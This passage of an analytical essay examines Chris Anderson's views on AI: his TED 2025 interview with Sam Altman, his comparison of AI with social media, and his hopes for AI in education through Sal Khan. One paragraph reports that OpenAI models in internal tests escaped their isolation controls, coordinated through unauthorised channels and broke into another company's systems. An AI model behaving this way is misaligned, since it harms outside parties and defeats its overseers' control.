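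Altman replied that companies hold products back all the time and that all but one of the main developers talk to each other. He wouldn't name the exception. He had already answered the question about inevitability by saying that AI "is going to happen", like a discovery in fundamental physics, and that people who met it with fear would be overtaken by others who used it. This is very close to the attitude Harris had described, but Anderson didn't point that out.

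Speaking for himself, Anderson said that if the problem is a collective belief, the solution is to bring people together and make a different agreement. He asked whether Altman would come to a small summit of ethicists, technologists and heads of AI companies to settle on safety lines for the whole world. Altman said that of course he would, but that he was more interested in what hundreds of millions of users wanted than in "small elite summits", and that AI now made it possible to ask them. The audience applauded. Anderson answered that crowds have a long record of unintended consequences and can't always see where the next step leads. Altman said that a hundred people in a room have the same record, but he granted the point about crowds and hoped that AI would make people wiser.

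Altman's jibe about elites was fair. A few invited experts setting limits for the world would themselves concentrate power, and Anderson had said in 2023 that technologists couldn't hold this conversation alone. But polling users doesn't solve the problem Anderson had raised. Users' wishes are a reasonable guide to rules for offensive images, which was Altman's example, while a race between a handful of companies can end only if those companies agree. A belief in inevitability is also only part of the difficulty, because a company that would gladly slow down may still keep going if it can't check that its rivals have stopped. Anderson didn't say how his summit would deal with that.

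Anderson said less about government oversight. He reminded Altman, with evident approval, that Altman had proposed to the US Senate an agency to license AI development. Altman no longer thought that proposal was quite right. He still wanted external safety testing for very advanced models, perhaps under a framework that the companies created themselves. Anderson remarked that we might want a safety *agency* even though *agency* is what is unsafe, and went on to his next slide. He never asked who would do the testing or whether the testers could block a release.

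At the end, Anderson told Altman that what he had built was incredible, and that he would soon face some of the biggest opportunities, moral challenges and decisions "of perhaps any human in history". He said everyone in the room would be "cheering you on to do the right thing". VentureBeat quoted the middle of this as a sobering observation and left out the praise and the cheering. The full passage is warmer, and also stranger, because Anderson had earlier asked what entitled Altman to so much power.

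### Reactions, and the agents of 2026

VentureBeat's headline called the conversation the year's "most uncomfortable" and important AI interview, and its reporter thought concrete answers on safeguards were still hard to get. The blogger Manton Reece, writing a week later, found it awkward and tense but worth watching, and probably the most he had seen Altman pressed on the big issues (Reece, 2025). Another blog post, *Chris Anderson interviews Sam Altman at TED 2025*, describes Altman as guarded and often annoyed, and notes that he answered the question about his own values by explaining OpenAI's goals.

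Altman complained on stage that Anderson's questioning was repetitive and came from someone who didn't like AI. Anderson did repeat himself, but Altman had left much of the question unanswered. The first ten minutes make it hard to believe that Anderson dislikes AI. If anything, he was too polite, because he asked pointed questions and then often accepted answers to different ones.

Fifteen months later, some of OpenAI's agents did get onto the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in internal tests got around the controls isolating them, worked together through unauthorised channels and broke into another company's systems. They were trying to pass a test, whereas in Anderson's example a malicious user sends the agents out. OpenAI did stop them, but only about a week after the break-in, and one of its teams had seen early signs in May.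 The company called the incident a "warning shot". When another case came to light, it promised a voluntary framework for reporting such behaviour. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits".

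## What Anderson says about AI in his book, interviews and posts

Since the start of 2024, Anderson has published a book and given several interviews. Both let him state his views more directly than he can when interviewing others. He mostly discussed social media. His most developed view of AI in these sources is a comparison with social media, and it is more hopeful than his questions to Altman were.

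### The book and the interviews around it

In *Infectious Generosity*, published in January 2024, Anderson urges nonprofits, philanthropists and everyone else to give more boldly and to use the internet to spread generosity. That month an interviewer for *The Chronicle of Philanthropy* (2024) quoted a line from the book, "Threats, outrage, and disgust are compelling. Earnest goodness, alas, is boring", and asked him whether the algorithms had to change before kindness could go viral. Anderson, who didn't mention AI in his answer, wanted to work on both at once. He said the algorithms "absolutely should change" and the public should press the platforms to change them, but he also credited most of the companies with serious internal efforts to serve the public good.

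AI had a small part in promoting the book. In its description of his talk *It's Time for Infectious Generosity. Here's How*, TED invites viewers to meet the "Infectious Generosity Guru", an AI system meant "to help you help others". This doesn't conflict with Anderson's signature on the Statement on AI Risk, which isn't a call to avoid today's AI.

Anderson seems not to have discussed AI in two long podcast conversations. Sam Harris (2024), in *Generosity, Cynicism, and the Future of Doing Good*, lists about twenty topics that he and Anderson discussed, including cynicism in the technology industry and digital business models, but not AI. The economist Steve Levitt interviewed Anderson for People I (Mostly) Admire's *Chris Anderson on the Power of TED* (2024), and the episode's notes cover lasting institutions, generosity and public speaking. Anderson may still have mentioned AI in passing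 on either show.

James Harding, the editor of the news organisation Tortoise, did ask Anderson about AI. The notes to Tortoise's *Chris Anderson on why the internet is making us meaner* mention "his concerns about artificial intelligence" as a topic but don't name any. Judging by the title, he may have feared that AI would make people meaner, as he thinks the internet has. He may equally have talked about loss of control, which he had pressed Brockman on in 2023.

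The notes to UKTN's *The crushing disappointment of the collapse of tech ideals* (2025), a podcast episode from 31 March 2025, contain a stronger word. They promise that Anderson will discuss why developments in AI are "terrifying". The word may be the producer's. But eleven days later Anderson told Altman that things could go "horribly wrong", so it probably isn't far from what he said. (TED's staff chose the same word for the theme of the 2027 conference, "Our terrifying, exhilarating future", which TED announced in July 2026, after the handover.)

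According to UKTN, Anderson was also crushingly disappointed by the collapse of the technology industry's ideals over the previous 15 years, a collapse that Musk's behaviour embodied. Someone who thinks the industry's leaders have abandoned their ideals has less reason to let a few of them make the decisions about AI.

Nothing quotable turned up in searches for Anderson's posts about AI on LinkedIn and X (@TEDchris), or for his stage remarks about it at TED2024 and TED2026. Axios reported that the 2024 programme favoured people building AI, who mentioned the risks only briefly. Anderson questioned one of them, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, after Suleyman described AI as a new digital species in his talk *What is an AI anyway?* (2024). TED was also using AI to translate its talks, keeping each speaker's voice and matching the face to the new language. Anderson was running TED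 at the time, so the decision to use the technology is probably better evidence of his attitude to today's AI than the choice of speakers.

### AI and social media

Anderson compared the two technologies in an interview with the news agency AFP as he handed TED over to Sal Khan, the founder of the online school Khan Academy. Chapman, in *Exiting TED leader clings to tech optimism*, doesn't date the interview. The article must have appeared on or after 15 October 2025, when TED (2025) announced Khan's appointment, and before Anderson's birthday in 2026 if it gives his age correctly as 68.

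His argument about social media, which expands on what he had told Steven Johnson in 2022, has four steps:

1. The platforms sell advertising, so they earn more the longer people stay.
2. Their algorithms therefore favour whatever holds people's attention, however disturbing or unhealthy it is.
3. The content that works best makes people "see the world as frightening" and see other groups as a threat.
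4. Social media has therefore become "the single biggest contributor to our dysfunction", and to many people's falling out of love with technology.

He then said "you could argue" that "AI used right" can help people become "their best selves", whereas social media often helps them become their worst selves.

The first two steps describe an incentive that is hard to deny. The third is less certain, because advertising may not be why frightening content does so well. Anderson wrote in his book that people find threats and outrage compelling and goodness boring. If so, a subscription platform that showed people whatever they clicked on would have much the same problem. Advertising gives the company a reason not to fix the problem, but removing advertising wouldn't be enough to solve it.

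Step four is a ranking, but Anderson gave Chapman no comparison with other causes of division, such as economic change or politicians' conduct. Researchers disagree even about narrower claims about social media. At TED2026, which Anderson co-hosted, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt blamed social media and screen time for rising depression and anxiety among teenagers. According to Jump Associates' *Lessons from TED 2026* (2026), the psychologist Candice Odgers replied in a later talk that the data don't support his conclusions. Their dispute is about teenagers' mental health and wouldn't settle whether social media divides societies, but it does suggest that "single biggest" is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

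The bigger difficulty is that Anderson compares what social media *often* does with what AI *could* do if people used it well. Almost any technology looks good when its best use is compared with another's typical use. In the same interview he said that the internet, "used the right way", can be "the most glorious gift", so by his own account a technology can be good when used well and still do enormous damage in practice.

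Tristan Harris had made nearly this objection at TED. In his TED talk *The Narrow Path* (9 April 2025), he said that people at TED often dream about what a new technology makes possible and seldom ask what is probable. He thought they had made this mistake with social media and didn't want them to repeat it with AI. Anderson knew the talk, since he put another of its arguments to Altman two days later. A year later, according to TED's *Bold ideas, big stakes* (2026), Haidt concluded that people should demand proof that AI is safe before they give it to children.

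### Whether AI has a better business model

If Anderson is right that advertising spoiled social media, the obvious way to predict what AI will do is to ask who pays for it. He pays for ChatGPT himself. A company that charges a flat monthly fee has less reason to prolong each visit, because every extra answer uses computing power and brings in no extra revenue. But it needs customers to renew, and they may do so because a chatbot flatters them or keeps them company, as well as because it helps them think.

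Subscriptions also cover only some users. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, which brings the incentive in Anderson's first step into the most widely used AI product. With a memory feature like the one that excited him in April 2025, a chatbot can use a person's interests and worries to give better advice, but it can also learn what keeps that person talking or buying.

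There is still a decent argument for Anderson's view. The user's own purpose has more influence on what a chatbot says than on what a social media feed shows. A feed chooses what to show people, who may have opened it with nothing particular in mind. A chatbot mostly responds to requests, so someone who wants to understand fractions can get an explanation of them. This advantage shrinks if the company trains the chatbot to suggest the next topic, or if the user's purpose is bad.

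Anderson didn't tell AFP what he meant by "used right." He may have meant that users should have good intentions, in which case his hope depends on millions of people behaving better with AI than they did on social media. Or he may have meant that companies should build AI to serve its users, and his hope then depends on the incentives he blames for social media's failure.

### Sal Khan and the hope for education

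Anderson's best example is Khan, who he told AFP would be an ideal successor. Khan joined TED's board as "vision steward" and guides TED's long-term strategy while still running Khan Academy. TED said he would help it use technology, including AI, "to deepen human connection and understanding". In the same announcement, Anderson praised Khan for proving that technology and learning can serve humanity at scale "without losing integrity or heart".

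Khan Academy is a nonprofit, so it largely avoids the problem of advertising. Anderson kept TED a nonprofit too. He told TED Radio Hour in *Head of TED, Chris Anderson, on TED’s new chapter* (2025) that more than 80 organisations had come forward during the search for a successor, some offering nine-figure sums. He turned down the for-profit route because speakers and volunteers give their time for free, and he couldn't see that generosity lasting if everyone knew the owners would one day profit from it. Good Good Good's *TED announces new leadership* (2025) quotes a blog post in which he said TED had to stay free of "external commercial control". He evidently believes that who owns an organisation affects what it does. When Altman challenged him to name one sign of corruption, he had pointed to OpenAI's move towards profit.

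He also gave some idea of what he means by "best selves". On TED Radio Hour, he said that people listen to TED talks out of a desire to be their best selves, to learn more and to empower themselves, and that this is roughly what education is or should be. Researchers can therefore test part of his hope for AI by measuring whether people learn more with it.

Khan Academy's AI product is Khanmigo, which WVU's *Sal Khan* describes as both a tutor and a teaching assistant. Even a good tutor can't teach students who don't use it. Earnest goodness is boring, so a tutor that isn't designed to be addictive is at a disadvantage when competing with social media companies, which easily get teenagers' attention.

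Speakers at TED2026 disagreed about what technology does for children. Haidt criticized educational technology and AI as well as social media. TED reports that the entrepreneur Rapelang Rabana wanted to give children in sub-Saharan Africa solar-charged tablets that work offline and adapt to each child's level and pace. Many of those children leave school without learning to read, so even a mediocre tutor might be a large improvement for them, while a student who already has a good teacher has less to gain.

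Matt Wu spoke there about Schoolhouse.world, a nonprofit in which students tutor each other. According to TED's *Au revoir* (2026), students who name what changed their lives will probably never name a chatbot, only a person they connected with. If that's right, an AI tutor could raise test scores and still miss much of what Anderson means by "best selves".

TED now has a stake in whether AI helps people learn. On 14 April 2026, at the TED conference, Khan Academy, TED and the testing organisation ETS announced the Khan TED Institute, a higher education programme for what ETS (2026) calls the AI age, developed with companies including Google and Microsoft. Khan said the idea came out of conversations with Anderson, according to Spill's *Five things to know about the new Khan TED Institute*. Anderson had already told TED Radio Hour that the world spends trillions of dollars preparing children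 for a world that no longer exists, and that he pictured TED funding itself by charging for more relevant courses. Built In's *This $10K AI School Promises to Future-Proof Your Career* (2026) calls the institute's AI-centred curriculum an unproven approach. Anderson's hopes for AI in education may well be sincere, but he voiced them as a board member responsible for raising money, and he was talking about Khan, whose plans TED needs donors to fund.

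Anderson doesn't expect AI to replace people in any of this. He mentioned AI twice on TED Radio Hour, and both times he predicted that it would make human contact more valuable. In the age of AI, he said, people will want contact with "other flesh and blood human beings more than ever". TED has a financial interest in that prediction, since it charged $12,500 for a standard conference ticket in 2024. Lonely people might just as easily settle for a chatbot that is always available.
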